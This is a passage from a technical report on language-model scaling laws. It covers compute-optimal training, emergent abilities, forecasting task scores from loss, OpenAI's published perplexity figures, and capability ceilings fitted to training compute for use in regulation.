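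The recommended ratio of tokens to parameters at very large budgets also depends on the formula. For Farseer at 2 × 10^25 FLOP, the additive formula gives an optimum of about 380 tokens per parameter, and the new formula gives between 20 and 40. Under the new formula, the best ratio rises with compute on Meta's own grid but falls on Farseer.

### How flat the optimum is

With Hoffmann's unrounded constants, the 10^24 FLOP example has almost the same predicted loss at 20 and at 62 tokens per parameter. The table covers a much wider range of ratios at that budget.

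| Parameters | Tokens | Tokens per parameter | Loss, Hoffmann's unrounded constants | Loss, refitted constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 365 billion | 0.46 trillion | 1.25 | 1.938 | 1.976 |
| 91 billion | 1.8 trillion | 20 | 1.903 | 1.960 |
| 23 billion | 7.3 trillion | 320 | 1.907 | 1.979 |
| 5.7 billion | 29 trillion | 5,120 | 1.953 | 2.037 |

Making the 91-billion-parameter model four times smaller and training it on four times as many tokens raises the predicted loss by 0.004 with Hoffmann's constants and by 0.019 with the refitted ones. The increase is smaller with Hoffmann's constants partly because they put the optimal model size below 91 billion parameters.

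The refitted exponents are both around 0.36. Dividing N by four therefore multiplies the parameter penalty by about 1.65, while quadrupling D multiplies the data penalty by about 0.61. Since the two penalties start out nearly equal, their total rises by only about 13 per cent.

That 13 per cent represents a large difference in compute, because the reducible loss falls slowly as compute increases. A model with the best split could match the smaller model on half the budget, and the model in the bottom row on about an eleventh. These comparisons are least certain at the extremes, where the additive formula makes its largest errors. On Farseer runs with 56 to 158 tokens per parameter, the formula's predictions for the most expensive runs were off by 1.9 per cent on average, or about 0.04 at a loss of 2.

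### Why developers train small models for longer

According to Porian and colleagues, Sardana and Frankle (2023) added the compute expected for inference to the training compute and found that the optimal model was then smaller.

With the refitted constants, a model with 33 billion parameters trained on 10 trillion tokens has the same predicted loss, 1.96, as the one with 91 billion parameters. Training the smaller model takes about 2 × 10^24 FLOP, twice as much as the larger one, but at two operations per parameter it uses 1.2 × 10^11 fewer operations for each token it processes after training. These savings equal the extra training compute after about 8 trillion tokens. Below about 14 billion parameters, the parameter penalty alone keeps the predicted loss above 1.96, however much text the developer adds.

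Ruiloba Portilla compared the sizes of published models with the Chinchilla-optimal sizes for their budgets and found that the ratio is multiplied by about 0.58 each year, which halves it roughly every 15 months. The comparison counts only the active parameters of mixture-of-experts models, so the spread of that architecture may account for part of the trend.

A developer who trains a small model for a long time deliberately accepts a higher loss than the same compute could achieve. A curve drawn through such models therefore underestimates how far the same budget could lower the loss if that were the only goal. Under a cap of 10^24 FLOP, the developer in the example could not train the 33-billion-parameter model, and would have to choose between a lower loss and a model that takes less compute to run.

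### When there is not enough text

The formulas also assume that all D tokens are new. At 20 tokens per parameter, a budget of 10^26 FLOP calls for about 18 trillion tokens. A developer who has less text can train on it several times or spend the compute on a larger model.

According to Videau and colleagues, Muennighoff and colleagues (2023) adapted the additive formula to repeated text by replacing the actual numbers of tokens and parameters with smaller effective ones. Zhao and Ren (2026), in *Foundations of the Scaling Law*, give a simple model that helps to explain why repetition is worth less than new text. If a feature of language appears with probability q in each independent draw from the data, the chance of seeing it at least once in D draws is 1 − (1 − q)^D. Rereading the same text adds no new draws, so rare features missing from it stay missing. In their model one sighting is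 enough to learn a feature, which would make repetition useless, but a language model that needs several sightings would still gain something from it.

Suppose a developer has 10^24 FLOP but only 456 billion tokens, a quarter of what the 20-to-1 rule asks for. One pass over the text with a 365-billion-parameter model gives a predicted loss of 1.976 with the refitted constants. Four passes with a 91-billion-parameter model give 1.960 if repeated tokens are as good as new ones, and 2.005 if they add nothing. Four passes are better if a repeated token is worth at least 40 per cent of a new one. Since the developer can always choose the single pass, this shortage raises the predicted loss by no more than losing about half the budget would.

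A shortage of text should therefore push the optimum towards larger models. The published exponents for OpenWebText2, a dataset of only about 30 billion tokens, may show this effect. The Chinese developer DeepSeek found that the best model size grows as C^0.578 on this dataset, while Porian and colleagues, who hardly repeated any data, got an exponent of 0.518. They suspect that DeepSeek's runs repeated the text, but DeepSeek attributes its result to the dataset's higher quality.

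### One recipe on one dataset

For a fixed recipe, a curve fitted to the lowest loss at each compute budget can predict the loss well at slightly larger budgets. Porian and colleagues fitted such a curve to tuned runs of up to 2.6 × 10^19 FLOP, then trained a 901-million-parameter model with about three times that budget. Its loss of 2.943 fell on the predicted trend.

The same team also lowered the best loss at a given budget without changing the architecture or the text. At small budgets, shortening the warmup and tuning the optimizer settings each lowered it by up to 0.5. These gains almost disappeared at the largest budgets they tested, while the gain from learning-rate decay grew with compute. Decay clearly lowered the loss but barely changed the best ratio of tokens to parameters. A study can therefore find the right ratio and still be well above the lowest loss that the budget allows.

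Porian and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that L(N, D) would ideally be the loss of the best possible architecture trained by the best possible method. They tried only one configuration for each pair of N and D, which they chose with the help of earlier tuning.

The lowest loss at a compute budget is the minimum over all the ways of using that compute, and each completed run tests only one of them. A run that reaches a loss of 1.96 on 10^24 FLOP would show that the minimum is at most 1.96, but no number of such runs could rule out a minimum of 1.90.

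## From prediction loss to performance on tasks

A regulator who knew exactly how low the loss could go at 10^24 FLOP would still not know whether the model could find security holes in software. The loss averages over every kind of text, and any one task depends on a small part of it.

A model can improve greatly at a task while its average loss barely changes. In an invented example, one token in every thousand of the test text depends on arithmetic, and a model gives the right token a probability of 0.5 in those places. Better training data then raises that probability to 0.98 and changes nothing else. The loss on the arithmetic tokens falls from 0.693 to 0.020, which lowers the average loss by about 0.0007. On the refitted Chinchilla curve at 10^24 FLOP, a developer could get the same reduction with about 3 per cent more compute. But the chance of getting ten arithmetic steps right in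 a row rises from 0.1 per cent to 82 per cent.

### Tasks with several steps

If a task has n steps, the model gets each one right with probability p, and one mistake ruins the answer, then

P(success) = p^n.

Where each step is a single token, −ln p is the loss on that token.

| Success per step | Loss per step | Ten steps | A hundred steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.223 | 11% | practically 0 |
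| 0.90 | 0.105 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 0.98 | 0.020 | 82% | 13% |
| 0.999 | 0.001 | 99% | 90% |

As p improves steadily, the score on a long task therefore stays near zero for a while and then rises quickly. The formula assumes that the steps are independent and that the model never corrects a mistake. A model that checks its work can score higher than the table suggests.

A model's loss on a task's correct answers sets a minimum for its score, but no maximum below 100 per cent. Suppose each question has one right answer, to which the model gives probability q, and the average of −ln q over all the questions is 1. The average of q must then be at least e^(−1), so a model that samples its answers gets at least about 37 per cent right on average. But a model that gives the right answer a probability of almost 1 on nine questions out of ten, and e^(−10) on the tenth, also has an average loss of about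 1, and it scores about 90 per cent. If the loss is concentrated on even fewer questions, the score can be arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

### The dispute over emergent abilities

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper plots scores against training compute for several model families. On a test of three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero until about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, and Google's LaMDA models until about 10^23. On MMLU, models trained with about 10^22 FLOP or less did no better than guessing, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10^23 clearly did. Someone who had only the smaller models' scores could not have predicted those of the larger ones.

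Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023), in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, attributed apparent emergence to the scoring. They counted how many tokens would have to change to make each of the GPT-3 models' arithmetic answers right, and by this measure the models improved smoothly with size. With a larger set of questions, even the small models did better than chance under the original all-or-nothing scoring. In BIG-bench, more than 92 per cent of the apparent cases of emergence occurred under two metrics, one that requires an exact match and one that requires the model's top choice among several options to be correct. Zhao and Ren also name nonlinear scoring as a possible source of apparent emergence.

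This seems a good explanation for many of the jumps, but it is less comforting than the word "mirage" suggests. The all-or-nothing score is what matters for most purposes, since a program with one wrong line often doesn't run. The explanation would help forecasters if they could measure p on small models and extrapolate it precisely, but a small error in p can change the prediction a lot. In the table above, a model fails most ten-step tasks when p is 0.90 and solves most of them when p is 0.98.

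In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng, Dong and colleagues (2024) plotted task scores against loss instead of compute. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same text and tested them repeatedly during training. Models with the same loss got about the same score, whatever their size. On MMLU, school mathematics problems and two Chinese tests, scores stayed near chance until the loss reached about 2.2 and then rose. The same pattern appeared on the multiple-choice tests under smoother metrics, so the choice of metric cannot fully explain it.

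The value of 2.2 applies only to their text and tokenizer. Even if every ability had such a threshold, it would not fix the compute needed, because a better training recipe reaches the same loss with less compute. With the refitted exponent of 0.178, a recipe that cut the reducible loss by 10 per cent at every budget would reach the threshold with about 55 per cent of the compute. Wei and colleagues had already found 14 BIG-bench tasks on which a version of Google's PaLM with 62 billion parameters beat chance, while GPT-3 and LaMDA did not, although both had more parameters and more training compute.

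### Predicting scores in two steps

Developers often forecast a model's score on a task by predicting its loss from compute and then its score from the loss. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta did this for its largest Llama 3 model. Researchers trained small models on budgets from 6 × 10^18 to 10^22 FLOP and measured their loss on the correct answers to ARC Challenge, a set of school science questions. They extrapolated this loss to the planned budget of 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. Then they fitted an S-shaped curve from loss to accuracy, using the small models and the older Llama 2 models. The forecast was only slightly below the finished model's accuracy.

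That is an impressive result over more than three orders of magnitude, but Meta's case was fairly easy. Meta used the loss on the test's own answers, which is much more informative about test performance than the loss on general text. The Llama 2 models also had much larger budgets than the small runs, so their results showed where the second curve bends. Nobody has data from that part of the curve for an ability that no existing model has.

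Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, checked how often the second step works. They reanalysed results from Gadre and colleagues (2024), who had trained models of up to 6.9 billion parameters and proposed the relation

error = ε − k·e^(−γL),

where L is the loss and ε, k and γ are constants fitted to the data. Only 39 per cent of the 46 tasks followed it closely. On some of the others, models with a lower loss did worse, or first improved and then declined. Some tasks showed no trend or too much noise to find one, and on some the score jumped. Lourie and colleagues also found that an apparently harmless change, such as measuring the loss on a different text, could change the trend.

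Gadre and colleagues had reported accurate predictions from the same experiments, but for an average over 17 tasks they chose because a small model already did clearly better than chance on them. Averaging cancels much of the noise, and the selection excludes tasks on which progress had not started. Some of the failures that Lourie and colleagues count may be tasks that were too hard for every model in the set. This explanation doesn't help a regulator much, since the abilities that worry regulators are mostly ones that small models don't have.

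Even a successful fit of this kind predicts a typical score for one family of models, and other families score above or below it. Researchers who want an upper limit on scores have instead fitted one directly to compute, without using loss.

### OpenAI's perplexity figures

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, published the log-perplexity of the company's base models since GPT-3.5. A base model is a model before post-training, and log-perplexity is another name for loss. The models were tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code, which the company keeps out of training. Code is more predictable than ordinary prose, so these losses can't be compared with the values near 1.9 in the earlier examples.

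| Model | Log-perplexity | Average probability of the actual token | Ability Pachocki connects with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | about 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | about 0.91 | 40% | Productive chain-of-thought reasoning |
| A later model | about 0.76 | 47% | Solving open problems in mathematics |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% | Unknown |

The probabilities are geometric averages and assume natural logarithms. Small differences compound over a long text, so a fall in loss from 0.91 to 0.76 per token multiplies the probability of a typical 100-token passage by e^15, or about 3 million.

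Pachocki thinks that pretraining creates a model's abilities, and that prompting, fine-tuning and reinforcement learning mostly bring them out. OpenAI had been giving its models open mathematical problems for more than a year. When it upgraded to the model with a loss of 0.76, he writes, the model began answering long-standing questions one after another. He stresses that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70, but doesn't know what they will be and says that OpenAI may not be testing for them.

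He proposes that developers agree on common limits, based on loss and other measurements. No developer would cross a limit until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in their ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour, such as a successor to the current practice of monitoring a model's written reasoning. Part of his concern is that, perhaps as early as 2027, AI systems could make discoveries in pretraining research as quickly as they have in mathematics. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that he did not name a first limit or a date.

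If a developer found a way to train twice as efficiently, a limit on training compute would allow a better model, while a limit on loss would still stop the developer at the same loss as before. An employee of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, prefers loss to compute for this reason, according to the blogger thezvi (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*.

Pachocki lists four problems with his own measure:

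- Developers use different test texts and different training data, so their figures are hard to compare.
- Loss doesn't correspond directly to any task that people care about.
- It misses progress outside pretraining. Chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before answering, adds a great deal of capability without lowering the loss.
- Nobody knows the floor, or irreducible loss, of the test text.

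The comparison problem looks the easiest to solve. Microsoft tested its MAI-2 Base model on OpenAI's text with the same tokenizer and got a loss of 0.819, close to that of GPT-5.6 Sol's base model. In a statement reproduced by thezvi, Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, suggested that developers with other tokenizers could report the loss per byte of text instead of per token.

The omission of reasoning is much more serious for anyone who wants a ceiling. A loss limit of 0.70 would stop developers from improving the base model beyond that point but would not restrict what they did with it afterwards. Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 scaling study and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, also notes in a reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), that loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage. He published Anthropic's own loss curve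 and called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but he thinks a complete system of limits would have to make up for its drawbacks.

### The flat stretch from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2

OpenAI's graph may contain a large example of progress that loss does not measure. According to thezvi, it shows little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. He concludes that OpenAI's progress in those years came almost entirely from post-training and the move to reasoning models, with the larger GPT-4.5 as an exception.

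Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, an analysis for METR, fitted two straight lines to the OpenAI data. The loss falls by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The first line drops by only 0.07 to 0.09 in total, depending on which release of GPT-3.5 it starts from, and the loss fell by 0.08 between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 alone. This suggests that the loss barely fell between GPT-4 and February 2026, which supports thezvi's reading, although a fitted line is only a rough guide to individual models.

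The loss plausibly stalled because OpenAI stopped scaling up pretraining. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reported an estimate by Epoch AI, a research organisation, that GPT-5 used less pretraining compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI did not have enough chips for another hundredfold increase, and it had found cheaper ways to improve its models. In *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026), a commenter on the forum LessWrong, similarly explains the later drop by saying that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. Pachocki attributes the 2026 acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute.

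Toby Ord, a philosopher at Oxford who writes about AI scaling, suspects that the shape of the graph is an artefact of measurement. thezvi doubts this but thinks it is possible, partly because the test text is small. He also mentions that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used an older tokenizer than GPT-4o, and that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change.

A change of tokenizer could hide real progress. Suppose the test text has 1,000 tokens under the old tokenizer and 950 under the new one. GPT-4's loss of 0.91 per token gives a total of 910. A later model with the same loss per token under the new tokenizer would have a total of about 865, so it would predict the text 5 per cent better with no change in its per-token score. That improvement would be more than half as large as the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4. However, the change of tokenizer cannot explain the steep fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed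 tokenizers again. Microsoft's result makes it less likely that the recent low values come only from OpenAI's models having trained on similar in-house code, since Microsoft presumably did not train on OpenAI's code.

The flat stretch is therefore probably real, though perhaps less flat than it looks. If developers had agreed in 2023 on a limit slightly below GPT-4's loss, the limit might have allowed nearly everything OpenAI released until the end of 2025, including its first reasoning models.

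### Small differences in loss

Everyone in this debate agrees that each further reduction in loss costs more compute than the last. They draw opposite conclusions about capability.

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025), in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, argue that developers with small budgets will nearly catch up with the largest ones. They compare two developers who both start with $1,000, enough for about 10^20 FLOP. One always spends $1,000, while the other spends 3.6 times as much each year. Both benefit from hardware that improves by a factor of 1.4 a year and from training methods that improve by a factor of 2.8. The loss follows the Chinchilla curve,

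L = 1.7 + 1070·C^(−0.155),

where C now includes the gains from better methods. The following figures come from putting their values into this formula.

| Years | Poorer developer's loss minus richer developer's | Poorer developer's reducible loss divided by richer developer's |
|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 0.20 | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.09 | 7 |
| 20 | 0.01 | 52 |

The difference peaks after about three years and then shrinks, even though the richer developer is spending more than 300,000 times as much by the tenth year. The last row is not a forecast, because by the twentieth year the richer developer's budget would be roughly the annual output of the world economy.

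To connect loss with capability, Gundlach and colleagues fit an S-shaped curve to MMLU scores. The gap in scores between richer and poorer developers grows and then closes, like the gap in loss. But they calculated the models' losses from parameters and tokens instead of measuring them, and their curve levels off at 80 per cent because no model in their data scored higher. Some of the convergence therefore comes from the test and the fit. For tasks that require several correct answers, they raise the score to the power of the number of steps, and find that the richer developer keeps its advantage for longer. Because the curve levels off at 80 per cent, the success rate on ten-step tasks in their model cannot exceed 11 per cent at any budget.

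Gundlach and colleagues also make an argument that doesn't depend on a benchmark. They ask how many tokens of ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which of two models predicts it better, with a 5 per cent chance of error. The answer is about 2.65 divided by the difference in loss, so models with nearly equal losses are hard to tell apart. For the two models in the arithmetic example at the start of this section, the observer would need about 4,000 tokens. Yet one of them solves 82 per cent of ten-step problems and the other almost none, so models that are hard to tell apart on ordinary text can still differ hugely on a particular task. Gundlach and colleagues accept such exceptions and give elementary arithmetic as an example. They are also unsure whether their model applies to reinforcement learning and synthetic data, which change what a language model learns, or to competitive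 settings, where a small advantage can decide who wins.

Pachocki expects the reverse near the floor, where "smaller gains on perplexity will correspond to larger leaps in model intelligence". He gives no measurements, but the right-hand column of the table shows how this could be true. If capability depends on the difference in loss, the poorer developer catches up. If every halving of the reducible loss adds about the same amount of capability, the richer developer's lead keeps growing as long as its budget grows faster. Both assumptions fit the same loss curve, so better measurements of loss alone cannot show which is correct.

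The comparison has to be between capability and reducible loss, which requires knowing the loss floor. The model that began solving open problems had about half of GPT-4's reducible loss if the floor on OpenAI's test is 0.6, but three quarters of it if the floor is 0.3.

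## Ceilings fitted directly to compute, and how they fared on later models

Fitting test scores directly to compute avoids the uncertain step of predicting performance from loss. But two developers can use the same number of FLOP and produce very different models, so a curve fitted to average scores is weak evidence of how good a model could be at a given budget.

Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, compared 77 open base models from 21 families. A family is a series of models that one developer trained in much the same way at several sizes, such as Llama 2 with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters. They condensed each model's scores on eight tests into three numbers, which together account for about 97 per cent of the variation between models. The first number, a sort of general ability score, accounts for nearly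 80 per cent on its own. Within a family, this score S rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute:

S ≈ θ·log C + ν.

Compute accounts for more than 90 per cent of the variation within a family. But θ and ν differ between families, and nobody can calculate them from the budget alone.

Ruan and colleagues then tried to predict the scores of strong models from those of weak ones, on tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. Predictions based on the three numbers were accurate, and much better than those based on training compute. They published their formulas in May 2024 and checked them that September on 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, with similar success. However, getting the three numbers requires testing a finished model, so the method cannot replace a limit that has to work before training starts.

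The Phi family got clearly more out of its compute than the others. Ruan and colleagues think this is because its developers used other models to generate training data, and the compute count leaves out the compute used for that. A ceiling would have to hold even for Phi, so anyone estimating one has to fit it to the best models at each budget.

### A curve through the 98th percentile

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) fitted capability envelopes of this kind, which they call capability boundaries, and checked them against later models. This is the most direct test so far of whether a compute budget limits performance.

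Zhang and colleagues took most of their data from the Open LLM Leaderboard, where the company Hugging Face tested thousands of open models under the same conditions until March 2025. They tested about 2,400 more models, the latest from March 2026. For each model they recorded its score after post-training and the compute used to pretrain its base model, excluding post-training compute. Anyone can fine-tune an open base model, so a single pretraining budget can have more than a hundred scores.

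Ordinary regression fits a curve through the middle of the data, while quantile regression at the 98th percentile fits a curve with 98 per cent of the data below it. It minimises a total penalty, to which each model above the curve adds 0.98 times its distance from the curve and each model below adds 0.02 times its distance. Suppose 100 models have the same budget and two of them are above the curve. Raising the curve by one point removes 2 × 0.98 = 1.96 from the penalty and adds 98 × 0.02 = 1.96, so the total doesn't change. If three models were above the curve, raising it would lower the total.

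The curve itself has the form

q = y₀ + L / (1 + e^(−(a + βz))), with z = log₁₀ C.

This is an S-shaped curve that starts near y₀ and levels off at y₀ + L. Zhang and colleagues don't allow β to be negative, so the ceiling can't fall as compute grows. They also tried a more flexible curve, which did no better on later models.

Zhang and colleagues had good reasons not to use the highest score at each budget. The highest of 200 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 20, even if training methods haven't improved. One bad data point can also distort the curve. Benchmaxx, a model built from the 1-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, scored 83 per cent on BBH and 48 per cent on MATH Level 5. The next best model with the same base scored 36 and 8 per cent. The name suggests that its maker trained it for the tests, but Zhang and colleagues did not investigate the cause.

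These are their ceilings at 10^24 FLOP, the cap MIRI proposed. The scores from guessing follow from the number of answer options listed in Hugging Face's *Leaderboards documentation*, with each subtask weighted equally.

| Test | Content | Answers | Score from guessing | Ceiling at 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval | Following instructions about format | Written | 0% | 82.8% |
| BBH | 23 varied tasks, many of them reasoning puzzles | Multiple choice | about 29% | 70.0% |
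| MMLU-Pro | Exam questions in many subjects | Multiple choice | 10% | 56.3% |
| MATH Level 5 | Hard problems from school competitions | Written | 0% | 53.9% |
| MuSR | Long puzzles, such as murder mysteries | Multiple choice | about 34% | 53.5% |
| GPQA | Science questions at graduate level | Multiple choice | 25% | 42.4% |

The GPQA ceiling is less than a quarter of the way from chance to a perfect score. But Benchmaxx's 83 per cent on BBH is above the ceiling for 10^24 FLOP, even though its base model has only a billion parameters.

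### Checking the curve against later models

Zhang and colleagues divided the leaderboard results into four periods, the first ending in June 2024 and the others covering the next three quarters. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, using only compute budgets that occurred in both periods. Coverage is the share of new models that score no higher than the old curve, and the coverage error is that share minus 98 per cent. An error of −2 points means that 4 per cent of the new models beat the curve, twice the intended share.

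On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MuSR, the error stayed within 2 points in all three tests. On MATH Level 5, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, too many new models beat the curve, especially in the earliest test.

A curve that is too high always meets the margin of 2 points, because coverage cannot exceed 100 per cent and its error is therefore never more than 2 points. A ceiling of 100 per cent at every budget would always pass, while the fitted curves had an average error of 2.2 points over all six tasks. The penalty from the fitting procedure is more informative because it also grows when the curve is needlessly high. On later models it averaged 0.0049 for the S-shaped curve and 0.0062 for a flat line that ignores compute. A ceiling of 100 per cent would do worse than either, since its penalty would be 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.010 if the average model scored 50 per cent. Compute therefore helps to predict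 the top scores, but taking it into account lowers the penalty by only about a fifth compared with the flat line.

Zhang and colleagues list every base model with at least ten fine-tuned versions in a period. In the last period, these versions total about 1,100 models, and roughly nine in ten descend from base models already on the previous period's list. The last test therefore mainly shows that another three months of fine-tuning the same base models did not raise the top scores by much, and it could hardly have detected the effect of a better pretraining method.

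The 2,400 additional models are a harder test because some belong to families released after the leaderboard closed, such as Qwen3 and Gemma 3. The curves fitted to leaderboard data still lay above the best of these models on nearly every task. MATH Level 5 was again the main exception. The new models beat its curve mostly at large budgets and showed little sign of improvement at small ones. This is the study's best evidence for a lasting ceiling, but it covers only about a year and only open models that Zhang and colleagues could run themselves.

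According to the paper, a new kind of recipe or architecture could raise the ceiling at the same compute. This would be detected only after such models had been trained, when too many models in the next period beat the old curve. If a type of model that consistently does better is rare in the data, the true ceiling may already be higher than the fitted curve.

Even a perfectly estimated 98th-percentile curve would leave about 22 of the 1,100 models above it, and the method doesn't limit how far above it they can be. Zhang and colleagues want to tell a developer what a competent team can expect from a budget, so it makes sense for them to ignore the luckiest or strangest 2 per cent. But a government that bans large training runs is worried about those models. For that government, the curve limits what good teams achieve at a given date, which is weaker than a limit on what anyone could achieve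 at that date.

### Knowledge and reasoning

Zhang and colleagues also fitted ceilings to the number of parameters and the release date instead of compute. For models with 13 billion parameters, the ceiling on MATH Level 5 rose from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, and the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose from 15 to 52 per cent.

A model of this size reaches 10^24 FLOP after about 13 trillion tokens. If it were trained on 36 trillion tokens, like one of the models in the European Commission's examples, it would still use less than 3 × 10^24 FLOP. The table's 54 per cent ceiling, which Zhang and colleagues fitted without separating the data by date, is therefore probably far too low for the newest models at about that budget. The two numbers come from different fits, so the gap between them is not an exact measure of progress. But a regulator who had taken 54 per cent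 as the highest score possible with 10^24 FLOP would have been badly wrong, whether the higher scores came from better training data, better post-training or leaked test questions.

Zhang and colleagues checked for leaks on a related test, the 2025 AIME mathematics competition. They tested whether models released after the competition did better on it than expected from their scores on an older mathematics test. Among 90 models, they found a small difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.15). This is little evidence about leaks on MATH Level 5, whose questions were public before any of these models existed.

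Mathematics may have improved so much more than exam knowledge because one method can solve many problems, while each fact needs its own storage. A model can only answer a question about an obscure enzyme if the fact was in its training text and is stored in its parameters. Thinking for longer won't recover a fact the model never learned. A method for solving equations works for thousands of problems, so a small model can learn it well despite its limited capacity, and post-training can teach the model to apply it reliably. Hooker (2024) is otherwise sceptical about scale in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, but also accepts that larger models memorise more rare details.

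The gap between base models and finished models fits this explanation. Base models already score close to the ceiling on MMLU-Pro, so post-training adds little there, but they score far below it on MATH Level 5 and IFEval. A smaller set of leading models, many of them closed, shows a similar contrast. Their scores on GPQA Diamond, the hardest part of GPQA, rise clearly with compute, but their scores on MATH Level 5 and a mock AIME do not.

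I would expect the explanation to be partly right, but the six leaderboard tests do not divide neatly into knowledge and reasoning.

BBH and MuSR consist largely of reasoning puzzles, and their ceilings did not move. Ceilings were stable on the four multiple-choice tests and moved on the two that require written answers. Evaluation software usually scores multiple-choice questions by comparing the probabilities a model gives to the options. The model writes nothing down, so better written reasoning would hardly affect its score. The format of the tests may therefore explain the stable ceilings as well as their content does.

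According to the fit, size still matters for mathematics. In the latest data, ten times as many parameters multiply the odds of success at the ceiling by about 5.8 on MATH Level 5 and about 3.0 on MMLU-Pro, assuming that Zhang and colleagues used natural logarithms. The middle row below gives their estimates, and the other two rows are calculated from these factors.

| Parameters | Ceiling on MATH Level 5 | Ceiling on MMLU-Pro |
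|---|---|---|
| 1.3 billion | 73% | 27% |
| 13 billion | 94% | 52% |
| 130 billion | 99% | 76% |

A 13-billion-parameter model has almost no room left to improve on MATH Level 5, so larger models can't show much advantage on that test, though they might on a harder mathematics test. The limit on knowledge doesn't account for small models that can look facts up instead of storing them, because none of the six tests allows that.

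### Small models that beat large ones

Hooker argues that compute is a poor guide to what a model can do, and calls current compute thresholds "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk". Llama-3 8B easily outperforms Falcon 180B, which has more than 22 times as many parameters. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. In two years of results from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard, she finds a growing number of models with over 13 billion parameters that score below the best model with fewer than 13 billion. The causes she names include better optimisation and better data, since removing duplicates and weak material lets a developer reach the same performance with less training. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI*, she made the case again in 2025 in *On the Slow Death of Scaling*, using the same pairs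 of models.

Pairs such as Falcon 180B and Llama-3 8B show that a large model can perform badly, so a large training budget doesn't prove high capability. They don't refute a compute ceiling, because Falcon 180B could be far below the ceiling for its budget while Llama-3 8B is at or below the ceiling for its own. To refute a ceiling, a small model has to exceed the one for its own budget.

The pairs also compare parameter counts, which can differ much more than training compute does. If the 8-billion-parameter model was trained on four times as much text as the 180-billion-parameter one, it used between a fifth and a sixth of the compute, even though it has less than a twentieth of the parameters.

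Hooker's other plot, which is harder to rebut, tracks the best score of any model with up to 13 billion parameters, and that score rises quickly. Hugging Face's *Performances are plateauing, let's make the leaderboard steep again* describes the same trend towards smaller and better models across about 7,400 entries. If the best small models keep improving, a ceiling based on last year's small models will be too low, unless the improvement comes entirely from training with more compute.

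Zhang and colleagues repeated Hooker's analysis on both versions of the leaderboard. On the first version, small models were catching up on many tests. In the third of the four periods examined, more compute clearly raised the ceiling only on MMLU, with little or no gain on the other tests. But Hugging Face had retired those tests because models were reaching human scores on some and developers had included questions from others in their fine-tuning data. On the second version, which used harder tests, large models kept more of their lead on MMLU-Pro and GPQA and lost more of it on MATH Level 5. Hooker's trend is therefore real, but part of it comes from tests that had become too easy or had leaked.

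The two studies disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Both teams accept that a model's compute is a poor predictor of its score, and Ruan and colleagues' results explain this by showing that the constants differ from one model family to the next. Zhang and colleagues add that the top scores at each budget are more regular than the scores of individual base models, where a larger budget often goes with a lower score. When they condensed their six tests into three numbers, as Ruan and colleagues had done, only the ceiling on the first number rose clearly with compute. The ceilings on the other two were almost flat, so the strengths those numbers measure seem to depend mostly on something other than compute.

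The main disagreement is over how long a fixed compute threshold can last. Hooker recommends a threshold that moves automatically with each year's models, combined with an index of several performance measures. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds: Features and Functions in AI Regulation*, defend compute thresholds as one tool among many and consider it misguided to ask whether capability thresholds are better, since regulators can use both. Zhang and colleagues' results support a moving threshold for mathematics, where a ceiling fitted to the leaderboard was out of date within a year, but the ceiling fitted to the same leaderboard for MMLU-Pro still held in March 2026.

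## How better training methods raise what the same budget buys

A capability ceiling estimated from today's models goes out of date when developers find better ways to train. Researchers call this algorithmic progress, which can mean getting the same result with less compute or a better result with the same compute. Forecasters mostly quote the first, but anyone who wants to cap training compute needs the second, because it shows how much models can improve while the budget stays fixed.

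### Two forms of the same progress

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated both forms from the same data. They first placed 179 models on a single scale, using 1,324 scores on 38 tests. In their fit, a model with capability S takes a test of difficulty d and scores

score = σ(α(S − d)),

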